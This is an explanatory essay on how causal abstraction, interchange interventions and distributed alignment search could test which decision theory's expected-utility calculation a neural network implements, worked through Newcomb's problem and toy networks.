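# Causal abstraction as a test of which decision algorithm a neural network implements

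## Decision theories, expected utility and the inside of a network

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between acts whose outcomes are uncertain. Its central quantity is expected utility, the average utility of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates why these probabilities have to depend on the act with a student who decides against studying for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, but this ignores that studying makes passing more likely. Philosophers disagree about what kind of dependence should count. Evidential, causal and functional decision theory differ on this, so they calculate expected utility differently.

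Causal abstraction comes from the study of how neural networks work and gives conditions under which a network carries out a particular algorithm. In a proposed experiment, a researcher would write each decision theory's calculation as an algorithm, then intervene on a network's internal states to find out which of these algorithms, if any, the network runs. Researchers developed the tools for such an experiment for other tasks, such as adding numbers or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

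### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard case on which the theories disagree. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick (1969) first discussed it in print, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the choice, put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor is reliable, the agent knows how the setup works, and nobody can alter the boxes now.

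| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. The conflict does not require a near-infallible predictor, since with these payoffs one-boxers come out ahead on average when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of argument over the problem without a consensus.

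*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) distinguishes the theories by the question an agent asks when choosing. An evidential decision theorist asks which act she would be most glad to learn she had performed, and takes one box, because one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there. A causal decision theorist asks which act would cause the best outcome, and takes both boxes, because her act does not affect what they already contain. A functional decision theorist asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, and takes one box, because the predictor's model of her follows the same procedure and would have returned the same output.

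Evidential, causal and functional decision theorists all maximise expected utility, but they define the expectation differently. Sjölander (2026) makes this point about the first two in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. The evidential theorist maximises conditional expected utility, weighting outcomes by their probability given that she performs the act. The causal theorist maximises interventional expected utility, weighting outcomes by their probability if something brought the act about from outside. The functional theorist maximises logical-counterfactual expected utility, which supposes that her decision procedure returns a given output wherever it runs.

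That supposition is the least familiar of the three, and Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with two calculators. If both work properly and somebody enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both display 7336, although no signal passes between them. Anyone who imagines one calculator giving a different sum should therefore imagine the other giving it too. Likewise, when a functional decision theorist imagines deciding differently, she imagines that an accurate forecast of her decision would have been different too.

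Functional decision theory, unlike evidential decision theory, does not take every correlation between an act and an outcome into account. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The standard evidential theorist abstains, since smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. The causal theorist smokes. The functional theorist also smokes, because a lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning.

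### Why choices do not reveal the calculation

An agent's choices in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem seem to be enough to identify its decision theory. An agent that one-boxes and abstains follows evidential decision theory, one that two-boxes and smokes follows causal decision theory, and one that one-boxes and smokes follows functional decision theory.

This works only for textbook agents with textbook beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some refined versions of evidential decision theory recommend smoking in the smoking lesion problem and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as causal decision theory does. Neal argues that a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating the thoughts of the person who chooses. That person then cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and if she is the simulation, her choice does cause the million to go into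 the box. On this argument, causal decision theory recommends taking one box. The argument assumes that a simulated person is conscious in the same way as a real one, which can be doubted. Even if the argument fails, a choice depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on its calculation, so a causal theorist with unusual beliefs can make the same choices as an evidential one.

A worse problem is that there may be no calculation at all. A program could consist of a lookup table with one entry, which answers "one box" if the word "predictor" occurs in the question. On Newcomb's problem, it would give the same answer as evidential and functional theorists, although nothing in it represents a probability or a payoff. It would also collect the money because, as Yudkowsky and Soares stress, the predictor fills the box according to what the agent will decide, regardless of how the agent reaches that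 decision. They mention another rule that ignores probabilities and payoffs, which is to pick whichever action comes first alphabetically. If the options are named "one box" and "two boxes", this rule also one-boxes.

A tester can easily detect the one-entry table by changing the amounts in the boxes. If the transparent box holds $1 million and the opaque box holds at most $1,000, taking both is the right choice under all three theories, but the table still answers "one box". A second entry would correct this answer, and more entries could handle further questions. For any finite list of questions, some table gives the same answers as an ideal evidential theorist. Asking more questions does make a small table less plausible, but this is evidence about how much the system has to store or compute, and only indirectly about which calculation it performs.

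A language model could give the usual answer to Newcomb's problem without weighing the options, because arguments about the problem are easy to find in the human text it learns from. A model can also one-box because a prompt tells it to. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists a behaviour called "one-box-tendency", with one instruction to answer as someone who trusts predictive systems and a contrasting one to answer as someone who prefers immediate, guaranteed rewards. This contrast poorly matches the philosophical one, since causal decision theorists take both boxes because their choice cannot affect the contents, not because they are impatient. A model could follow either instruction perfectly without comparing expected utilities.

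A lookup table and an expected-utility calculation that agree on every question in a test can disagree on other questions, and the test results don't show which ones. The Stanford AI Lab criticises behavioural evaluation in general on the same grounds, saying that its limits show when a system is used in settings unlike those its developers tested.

### What there is to look at inside

A neural network is a calculation on lists of numbers that represent an input, such as a sentence. The first layer multiplies these numbers by fixed weights, adds up the products and usually passes each sum through a simple function. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results, and the last layer produces the output, which in a language model is a score for every possible next word. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding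 AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn", because developers choose the training procedure and the training sets the weights.

A neural network is unusually convenient to experiment on. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) points out that a network is a closed system with nothing hidden in it. An experimenter can record every activation on any input. They can also stop the computation partway, overwrite some activations, and let the remaining layers run from there, but it is hard to interpret what the activations mean.

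A toy network from the same paper shows both operations. It takes three whole numbers and returns their sum. It has three activations between input and output. The first holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the sum of all three, and the last holds only the third number. For the input 1, 3, 5, recording these activations gives 4, 9 and 5, and the output is 9.

Overwriting the network's activations shows that its output depends only on the one that holds the full sum, 9. Replacing the 9 with 15 changes the output to 15, but replacing the 4 with 100, or the 5 with any other number, leaves the output at 9. This is because the final layer gives the full sum a weight of one and the other two activations a weight of zero. The 4 and 5 look like traces of adding the first two numbers and then adding the third, as a person would, but the network doesn't use the partial sum to produce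 its output.

### Why decoding a quantity is not enough

A researcher who only recorded activations would have drawn the wrong conclusion. This mistake is easy to make with the most common recording method, the probe or probing classifier, which is a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes it as one of the prominent methods for analysing language networks, with known shortcomings. In the toy network, a probe for the sum of the first two numbers would score 100%. Geiger and colleagues built the example to show that activations can correlate perfectly with a property and still have no causal effect on the output.

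Probes are especially likely to mislead when they are used to study decision calculations. Suppose a researcher gives a language model thousands of variants of Newcomb's problem, with different payoffs and predictor accuracies, and trains a probe that accurately reads the conditional expected utility of one-boxing from a middle layer. The numbers in the prompt determine that expected utility, so any layer that still carries them contains enough information to calculate it, and a flexible probe can do the calculation itself. A probe for the difference in causal expected utility between two-boxing and one-boxing would have an even easier task, because that difference is exactly the contents of the transparent box. Both probes could succeed on the same network, even if it uses neither quantity.

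*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two checks on probes. The first, called the control task, assigns random labels to words and tests whether the probe can learn those too. If it can, its success on the real labels may be due in large part to memorisation. This guards against an overpowerful probe, but it doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. To test that, Elazar and colleagues located the direction in activation space from which a probe reads a property, removed it, and measured how much the network's performance changed.

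Researchers can measure the gap between what a probe can read in a trained network and what the network uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had to judge statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They split the model's activations into many separate features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-describes activations as sums of a few features at a time. They then ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only two features were in the top sixteen of both lists. Deleting sixteen features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and deleting fifty-four flipped it on 27%. Deleting sixteen features that mattered only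 to the probe flipped it on 6%, and deleting sixteen random ones flipped it on 1%. This is one probe on one model, and the contrast was weaker, at 12% against 8.5%, when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half. Even then, the features that the probe weighted most heavily were a poor guide to which features changed the answer.

Probing can also miss activations that affect a network's answer and pick out ones that don't. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on vision networks that count objects in an image. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations with ones from another image did not change the network's answer. In middle layers, the same kind of replacement did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

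To count as an expected utility, a number inside a network must match the expected utility's value and also play the same causal role as it does in the decision theory's calculation. If some group of activations in a network that answers Newcomb's problem represents the predictor's reliability, then overwriting it with the value it takes for a predictor who flips a coin should turn an evidential one-boxer into a two-boxer, while a causal theorist should still choose both boxes. The lookup table has no such part to overwrite. Geiger and colleagues test whether their networks' internal representations play the same causal role as the variables of a hypothesised algorithm, a condition that the theory of causal abstraction states formally. For a network that answers Newcomb's problem, the hypothesised algorithm would be a decision calculation.

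## How causal abstraction and interchange interventions work

### Algorithms and networks as causal models

Causal abstraction compares an algorithm with a neural network by describing both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a function for each variable that computes its value from other variables. For example, a model of an algorithm that adds three numbers from left to right has three inputs, a partial sum (the first input plus the second), a copy of the third input, and a total (the partial sum plus the copy). Running the model on 1, 3 and 5 means setting the inputs to those values and applying the functions in order, which gives a partial sum of 4, a copy of 5 and a total of 9.

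A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and its weights determine the functions that relate them. The network is the low-level model, and the candidate algorithm is the high-level model. The algorithm can be much simpler than the network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues note that even a fully connected network can match an algorithm with only a few connections.

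A hard intervention replaces the function that computes a variable with a constant. If the inputs are 1, 3 and 5 and we set the partial sum to 9, the partial sum no longer depends on the first two inputs, and the total becomes 9 + 5 = 14. Overwriting an activation in a network is a hard intervention on the low-level model.

### One interchange intervention, step by step

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs a system on a base input and on a source input, then runs the base input again with one internal part set to the value it took on the source input. The experimenter could instead set an activation to any number, but a network's response to a number it never produces by itself would be hard to interpret.

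The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with the base 1, 3, 5 and the source 4, 5, 6. On the base, the left-to-right algorithm forms a partial sum of 4 and returns 9. On the source, it forms a partial sum of 9 and returns 15. Setting the partial sum to 9 in the base run gives 9 + 5 = 14. If some part of a network plays the same role as the partial sum, then copying its value from the source run into the base run should make the network return 14 too.

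The toy addition network described earlier has three activations, which hold the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and the third number. It fails this test at every position.

| Run | First activation | Second activation | Third activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 3, 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Source: 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 15 | 6 | 15 |
| Base, first activation from source | 9 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
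| Base, second activation from source | 4 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Base, third activation from source | 4 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The first activation holds the right number, but the output doesn't depend on it. Swapping in the source's value for the second does change the output, but it transfers the source's third number as well as the first two.

If the toy network's final layer gave the three activations weights of 1, 0 and 1 instead of 0, 1 and 0, the network would still add any three numbers correctly, and its activations would be the same on every input. But replacing the first activation with its value from the source run would now give 9 + 5 = 14, as the algorithm predicts. Neither a behavioural test nor a probe on the three activations could distinguish the two networks, because they differ only in how the final layer uses those activations.

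A single match between the network's output and the algorithm's prediction is weak evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Suppose a network adds the second and third numbers and then adds the first, so it never computes the sum of the first two. With the base 1, 3, 5 and the source 4, 3, 6, the left-to-right algorithm predicts 7 + 5 = 12. Replacing this network's activation for the first number with the one from the source also gives 4 + 8 = 12, because the base and the source share their second number. With the earlier source, 4, 5, 6, the network again returns 12, but the algorithm predicts 14.

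Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore ask for agreement on every pair of inputs. If each of the three numbers is a whole number from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs to test for the partial sum alone. If the network and the algorithm agree on all of these, and on the corresponding swaps for the third number, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

### The formal conditions

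Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, state the general theory behind these tests. Its basic relation is exact transformation, which involves two functions. One, τ, translates a complete state of the low-level model (the values of all its variables) into a complete state of the high-level model. The other, ω, translates interventions on the low-level model into interventions on the high-level model. The high-level model *H* is an exact transformation of the low-level model *L* if, for every low-level intervention *i* that ω covers,

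τ(state of *L* after *i*) = state of *H* after ω(*i*).

In words, translating the result of a low-level intervention gives the same answer as running the translated intervention on the high-level model. For example, if the first activation of the addition network with final weights 1, 0, 1 is set to 9 on the input 1, 3, 5, the activations become 9, 9, 5 and the output becomes 14. τ translates these into a partial sum of 9, a third number of 5 and a total of 14. ω translates the intervention into "set the partial sum to 9", and running the algorithm with that setting gives the same three values. In addition, if one low-level intervention fixes everything that another fixes and more, its translation under ω must include the other's translation.

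Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformation in 2017, in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Their version requires only that some suitable ω exist, whereas the 2025 version starts from a particular pair of τ and ω. The 2025 version also allows more kinds of intervention, and it leaves out probability because a trained network gives the same activations every time it processes the same input.

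Under exact transformation alone, τ can calculate a high-level variable from any mixture of low-level ones. Constructive abstraction also requires the low-level variables to be divided into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a leftover group that the abstraction ignores. Each high-level variable has a function that calculates its value from the values in its group. These functions determine τ and ω, and the high-level model is a constructive abstraction if it is an exact transformation under that τ and ω. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2019) made this relation explicit and gave examples of exact transformations that are not constructive abstractions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues trace the idea back at least to Simon and Ando in 1961.

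They also prove that any grouping of this kind can be done in three steps. The first drops the variables in the leftover group, the second merges each remaining group into a single variable, and the third merges values that the algorithm doesn't distinguish. For the addition network with weights 1, 0, 1, the first step drops the second activation, and the other two steps change nothing. In a network that compares shapes, the third step might merge many patterns of activation into the single value "same".

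A researcher knows in advance how to translate inputs and outputs between the network and the algorithm, but not what a pattern of activation in the middle of the network stands for. Interchange interventions take the value of a group of activations on an input to stand for the value of the algorithm's variable on the same input. Activation values that no input produces have no translation, so the experiment never uses them.

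This recipe can fail before any swap. Suppose a researcher pairs the partial sum with the third activation. The inputs 1, 3, 5 and 4, 5, 5 both set that activation to 5, but their partial sums are 4 and 9. No function can recover the partial sum from the activation, so the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that pairing.

### Why activations often need rotating

In the addition network with weights 1, 0, 1, a single activation represents the partial sum. Trained networks rarely have such a one-to-one match, because one activation often helps represent several things and one quantity is often spread over many activations.

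Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a network that computes logical "and". Its inputs *p* and *q* are 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two activations are

*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q* and *h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*,

where 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The network adds the two activations, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is above zero. It is right on all four possible inputs. The candidate algorithm stores *p* in one variable and *q* in another, and returns "true" if both are true.

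Suppose the base input is (false, true) and the source input is (true, true). If the algorithm's first variable takes its value from the source, both variables are true and the algorithm returns "true". The network's activations *h*₁ and *h*₂ are −0.34 and 0.94 on the base, and 0.60 and 1.28 on the source. Replacing the base's *h*₁ with the source's gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false". The algorithm is therefore not an abstraction of the network if each variable corresponds to a single activation.

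However, the activations are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives the coordinates 0, 1 for the base and 1, 1 for the source. If the researcher swaps the first coordinate and then rotates forward, the activations become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum minus 1.8 is 0.08, and the network outputs "true". Every other swap made in these coordinates also matches. The first result was negative only because the researcher looked at the activations along the wrong axes.

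The rotation is an example of an alignment map, a function that re-describes a network's activations so that parts of them can be paired with an algorithm's variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use invertible functions, which they call bijective translations. They prove that re-describing a model this way always yields an exact transformation of it. An invertible function loses no information, so the re-described model is the same model in other coordinates. An algorithm can then be a constructive abstraction of the re-described network even if it is not a constructive abstraction of the network in its original coordinates.

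Swapping a rotated coordinate changes several activations at once, and each of them can still depend partly on the base input, so the swap is not a hard intervention on any activation. *Causal Abstraction* extends the theory to operations like this, which turn a model's functions into new ones. Without restrictions, such operations could rewrite a model in any way, so the theory singles out sets of them that behave like hard interventions. Within such a set, two interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable overrides the first. Swaps of separate rotated coordinates meet both requirements.

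### Learning the rotation

In the "and" network, the researchers chose the angle themselves. In a trained network, they have to find the rotation for a layer that may have hundreds of activations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds this rotation by gradient descent.

The researcher picks a layer of the network and decides how many rotated coordinates to reserve for each of the algorithm's variables. Each training example consists of a base, one or more sources, the variables to swap, and the output that the algorithm gives after the swap. For each example, a program rotates the activations from the base run and the source runs with the current rotation *R*. It overwrites the reserved coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates back, and lets the rest of the network run:

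new activations = *R*⁻¹(unreserved coordinates of *R*·base + reserved coordinates of *R*·source).

The loss, cross-entropy, measures how far the network's answer is from the algorithm's. In these experiments, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the algorithm's output, summed over the examples. Gradient descent adjusts *R* to reduce this sum, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. *R* must remain an orthogonal matrix, so it can rotate or reflect the activations but cannot stretch them.

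Because DAS fits the rotation to the algorithm's predictions, a good score on the training examples could come from overfitting. Researchers therefore test the finished rotation on held-out combinations of base and source.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The "and" network has four possible bases and four possible sources, so there are sixteen ways to swap the algorithm's first variable. With that variable matched to *h*₁, the network and the algorithm agree on fifteen of the sixteen, an IIA of 94%. They disagree only on the swap worked through above, and after the rotation they agree on all sixteen.

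A score of 94% is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm calls for the answer "false" after twelve of these sixteen swaps, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. An IIA therefore means little unless it is compared with what guessing would achieve. Researchers also have to choose swaps that change something, because if the base and the source are the same input, the swap has no effect and IIA only measures ordinary accuracy.

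### The hierarchical equality experiment

In the main test of DAS, the input is two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. So A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are true, and A, B, C, C is false. Psychologists have used this task to test whether children and animals can recognise a relation between relations.

The natural hypothesis is that a system solves the task by checking each pair separately for equality and then comparing the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, draw this algorithm as a circuit of three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. One gate compares the first pair, another compares the second, and the third compares their outputs.

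Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a network that follows this circuit exactly. They chose the weights by hand so that four activations in the first hidden layer process the first pair and four others process the second. With three possible shapes, there are only 81 inputs. A base with one source gives 6,561 combinations, and a base with two sources gives 531,441, few enough for a computer to check them all. They used code to confirm that the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network. This shows that a network can meet the definitions, but leaves open whether training would ever produce such a network.

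Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 1.92 million examples. Its accuracy was perfect, even on objects absent from training. They then looked for the circuit's two intermediate results in each layer. They balanced the test swaps between "true" and "false", so guessing would score 0.50.

| Method of matching both equality results to the first hidden layer | IIA |
|---|---|
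| Search over groups of neighbouring neurons | 0.60 |
| Neuron-by-neuron match closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 |
| Rotation learned by DAS | 0.88 to 1.00 |

The DAS range covers different layer widths and numbers of reserved coordinates. The perfect score came from a layer of 16 neurons with eight coordinates for each of the two variables, which together filled the layer. In the second layer, DAS reached at most 0.67, and in the third it did little better than guessing. The circuit's intermediate results can therefore be found in the first layer, but the network has largely merged them by the third.

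The two neuron-by-neuron methods did badly, but they tried only a tiny fraction of the possible matches. The search looked at 32 groupings, while there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of 32. The researchers estimate that checking all of these would take 600 million seconds, or about nineteen years. DAS took 502 seconds. Some untried grouping might have scored better than 0.73, although nothing in gradient descent pushes a network's representations to line up with individual neurons.

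The published scores also come from the training swaps, and each is the best of three runs, so they are probably somewhat inflated. Overfitting is not a serious worry, because the training set had 640,000 examples and the largest rotation matrix had 1,024 entries. The researchers prepared another 19,200 examples for testing.

They also ran DAS with other algorithms. One stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparing to the last step. It solves the task perfectly, but its DAS scores in the first layer were only 0.49 to 0.52, so solving the task doesn't guarantee a high score. Another algorithm stores only whether the first pair matches, and its scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. This algorithm is compatible with the circuit because it is the same circuit with one intermediate variable dropped. A network that implements a detailed algorithm also implements coarser versions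 of it, so several algorithms can correctly match the same network.

As a further check, the researchers applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights, which performed the task at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks. It could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16 numbers in the input, because a wide random layer gives DAS many accidental structures to choose from. A perfect score in a layer of 16 neurons is therefore better evidence than the same score in a very wide layer.

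Matching a variable to a location also doesn't show whether the network has already computed the variable there. To test this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS again inside the coordinates it had assigned to "the first pair matches", to see whether they still stored the identity of the first object. The scores were 0.50 and 0.51, so the network seems to have discarded the identities and kept only the relation.

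A second experiment had a different outcome. It used the language model BERT, with extra training to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". The algorithm had one variable for whether the first word entails the second, and another for whether the sentence contains a negation, which reverses the answer. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in BERT's ninth layer. But the coordinates for the first variable split almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, so BERT had stored the two words but not yet computed the relation between them.

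The same could happen with a decision calculation. Coordinates that behave like an expected utility under every swap might actually hold payoffs and probabilities, which later layers multiply and add. The network would still match the algorithm under those swaps, but the researcher would have placed the multiplication too early in the network.

### Activation patching and causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions overlap with a more widely known technique, activation patching. Some researchers use "activation patching" to mean exactly an interchange intervention, while others also use it for setting activations to zero, replacing them with an average, or transforming them in some other way. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues suggest keeping it as the broad term for any intervention on a network's hidden activations.

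Causal abstraction adds a detailed prediction to patching. In a typical patching study, a researcher moves an activation from one run to another and measures how much the output changes. This shows that the activation carries some of the input's effect on the output, but not what the patched part computes. In causal abstraction terms, the high-level model in such a study is a chain of only three variables: the input, the patched part and the output. A richer algorithm predicts the particular output that each swap should produce, such as 14 in the addition example.

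Path patching intervenes on connections instead of activations. The experimenter moves a value from one part of the network to another while holding other routes at their base values. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that this is equivalent to several nested interchange interventions. In a decision calculation, path patching could help separate a probability's effect on one act's expected utility from its effect on another's.

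Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also starts from a hypothesised algorithm, but it replaces activations throughout the network with activations from other inputs, choosing only replacements that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. For example, if a certain activation is hypothesised to store the sum of the first two numbers, scrubbing could replace its value on the input 1, 3, 5 with its value on 2, 2, 7, because both sums are 4. Scrubbing also replaces activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with their values on random inputs. The hypothesis scores better the more of its performance the network keeps after these replacements.

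Scrubbing therefore checks that the output stays the same when the algorithm's variables stay the same. It does not set any of them to a new value to see whether the network's output changes to match. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that this leaves scrubbing unable to establish a correspondence between interventions on the algorithm and interventions on the network. We need that correspondence to know how a network would choose if it took the predictor to be less reliable.

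### Implementation as abstraction after translation

Researchers can measure agreement under interventions, but whether it amounts to implementing an algorithm is a philosophical question. On early accounts, a physical system implements a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the transitions correspond. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find, and later philosophers, notably David Chalmers, required the system's parts to mirror the computation's causal structure.

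Geiger, Harding and Icard make this requirement precise. They claim that a system implements an algorithm exactly when the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some translation (an invertible alignment map) from a permitted class. They argue that an explanation of behaviour should let us work out what would happen if things were different and how to control the system. An algorithm that meets their condition lets us do both, because every intervention on one of its variables corresponds to an operation on the system with the same effect.

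The test's result depends on which translations we permit. If we permit none, the left-to-right algorithm fails for the original toy addition network, with final weights 0, 1, 0, as the table of swaps showed.

Rotating the three activations does not help. Swapping a block of rotated coordinates changes the output by **p** · (source activations − base activations), where **p** is the projection of the output weights (0, 1, 0) onto the block. For the output to follow the partial sum and ignore the source's third number, **p** must have the form (1 − *t*, *t*, −*t*). Because **p** is a projection of (0, 1, 0), its squared length equals its second entry, *t*, so 3*t*² − 3*t* + 1 = 0, which has no real solution.

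If any invertible linear map is permitted, the algorithm succeeds. One such map keeps the first and third activations and replaces the second with the second minus the first. The new coordinates are 4, 5, 5 for the base 1, 3, 5 and 9, 6, 6 for the source 4, 5, 6. The output is the sum of the first two coordinates. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives 9, 5, 5, which maps back to activations of 9, 14 and 5 and produces an output of 14. The same works for every base and source, and for the third number. Yet the network's output doesn't depend on the first activation. The swap works because the alignment map adds the change in the unused partial sum to the second activation, which the output does depend on.

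Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a similar case with logic gates. Their circuit checks whether the first pair of inputs matches, but then ignores that check and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. An invertible translation turns it into the circuit of three XNOR gates. They acknowledge a strong intuition that their circuit does not really implement the three-gate algorithm, but they are inclined to accept the permissive definition as a minimal account of implementation and to explain the intuition differently. On their view, an implementation can be genuine without being a good explanation, which should also help predict what the system will do on new inputs or after further training.

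That is a reasonable position for a general theory of computation, but it makes any claim about a particular network depend on which translations are allowed. Without restrictions, and under mild conditions, every network implements every algorithm that has the same behaviour and is small enough to fit. "This network computes conditional expected utility" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher also states which alignment maps were allowed. For the trained equality network, the alignment map only needed to be a rotation.

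## The three expected-utility calculations written as causal models

To test whether a network computes conditional expected utility, a researcher needs a high-level model that sets out the calculation step by step. The decision theories supply formulas, but these don't specify which states of the world the model should distinguish or which intermediate results it should store.

### The formulas

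All three theories score an act *a* with a sum over its possible outcomes *o*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* if *a*) · U(*o*)

Here U(*o*) is the utility of the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidential, causal and functional decision theory as different interpretations of the "if".

Conditional expected utility interprets it as ordinary conditional probability, P(*o* | *a*) = P(*o* and *a*) / P(*a*):

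EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

The division is impossible if P(*a*) is zero, so Yudkowsky and Soares leave out any act that the agent is certain not to perform. An evidential theorist who starts out certain that she will take both boxes therefore takes both, whatever the payoffs.

Interventional expected utility uses the do-operator, which Judea Pearl developed for graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects:

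EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) · U(*o*)

The operation do(*a*) sets the act to *a*, recalculates everything that the act causally affects, and leaves all other probabilities alone.

An older form of the causal calculation does without the do-operator. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, David Lewis proposed in 1981 that the agent should divide the possibilities into hypotheses *K* about how the things she cares about depend on her acts:

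EU(*a*) = Σ P(*K*) · U(*K* and *a*)

In Newcomb's problem there are two such hypotheses, that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Their probabilities are unconditional, so the agent uses the same ones for every act.

Logical-counterfactual expected utility applies the do-operator to a different variable, the output *F* of the agent's decision function:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*F* = *a*)) · U(*o*)

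Nobody has a general method for working out what else changes when *F* does.

### Newcomb's problem at 99% accuracy

Suppose that utility is measured in dollars and that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. The probability that the opaque box is full is then 0.99 conditional on one-boxing and 0.01 conditional on two-boxing. The conditional expected utilities are

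one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

In the causal calculation, the act has no effect on the contents of the box, so the probability that it is full is the same number, *q*, for both acts:

one box: *q* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = 1,000,000*q*

both boxes: *q* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000 = 1,000,000*q* + 1,000.

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 for every value of *q*. In the functional calculation, setting *F* to "one box" changes both the forecast and the act, so the probabilities are again 0.99 and 0.01. The expected utilities are 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both.

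The causal theorist still has to get *q* from somewhere. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the problem, the agent has a predisposition to take one box or both, and the predictor detects it. If the agent's prior probability of one-boxing is *r*, then

*q* = 0.99*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.9, *q* is 0.892 and the causal expected utilities are 892,000 and 893,000. With *r* = 0.1, *q* is 0.108 and the expected utilities are 108,000 and 109,000. The predictor's accuracy therefore affects the causal theorist's expected utilities but never her choice. If a researcher changed a network's internal value for the accuracy and its expected utilities changed, she could not conclude from this that the network was evidential.

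### The variables in each model

Written as high-level models for Newcomb's problem, the calculations have these variables:

| Variable | Evidential model | Causal model | Functional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities of the four outcomes | Same in all three | Same in all three | Same in all three |
| Probability of a full box, used for one-boxing | *p*₁ = 0.99 | *q* | *f*₁ = 0.99 |
| Probability of a full box, used for two-boxing | *p*₂ = 0.01 | *q* | *f*₂ = 0.01 |
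| Expected utility of one-boxing, *V*₁ | 990,000 | 1,000,000*q* | 990,000 |
| Expected utility of two-boxing, *V*₂ | 11,000 | 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Output: the act with the higher expected utility | One box | Both boxes | One box |

The models use the same utilities and final comparison. They differ in how many state probabilities they contain and which variables those probabilities affect. In the evidential model, *p*₁ affects only *V*₁, and *p*₂ affects only *V*₂. In the causal model, *q* affects both.

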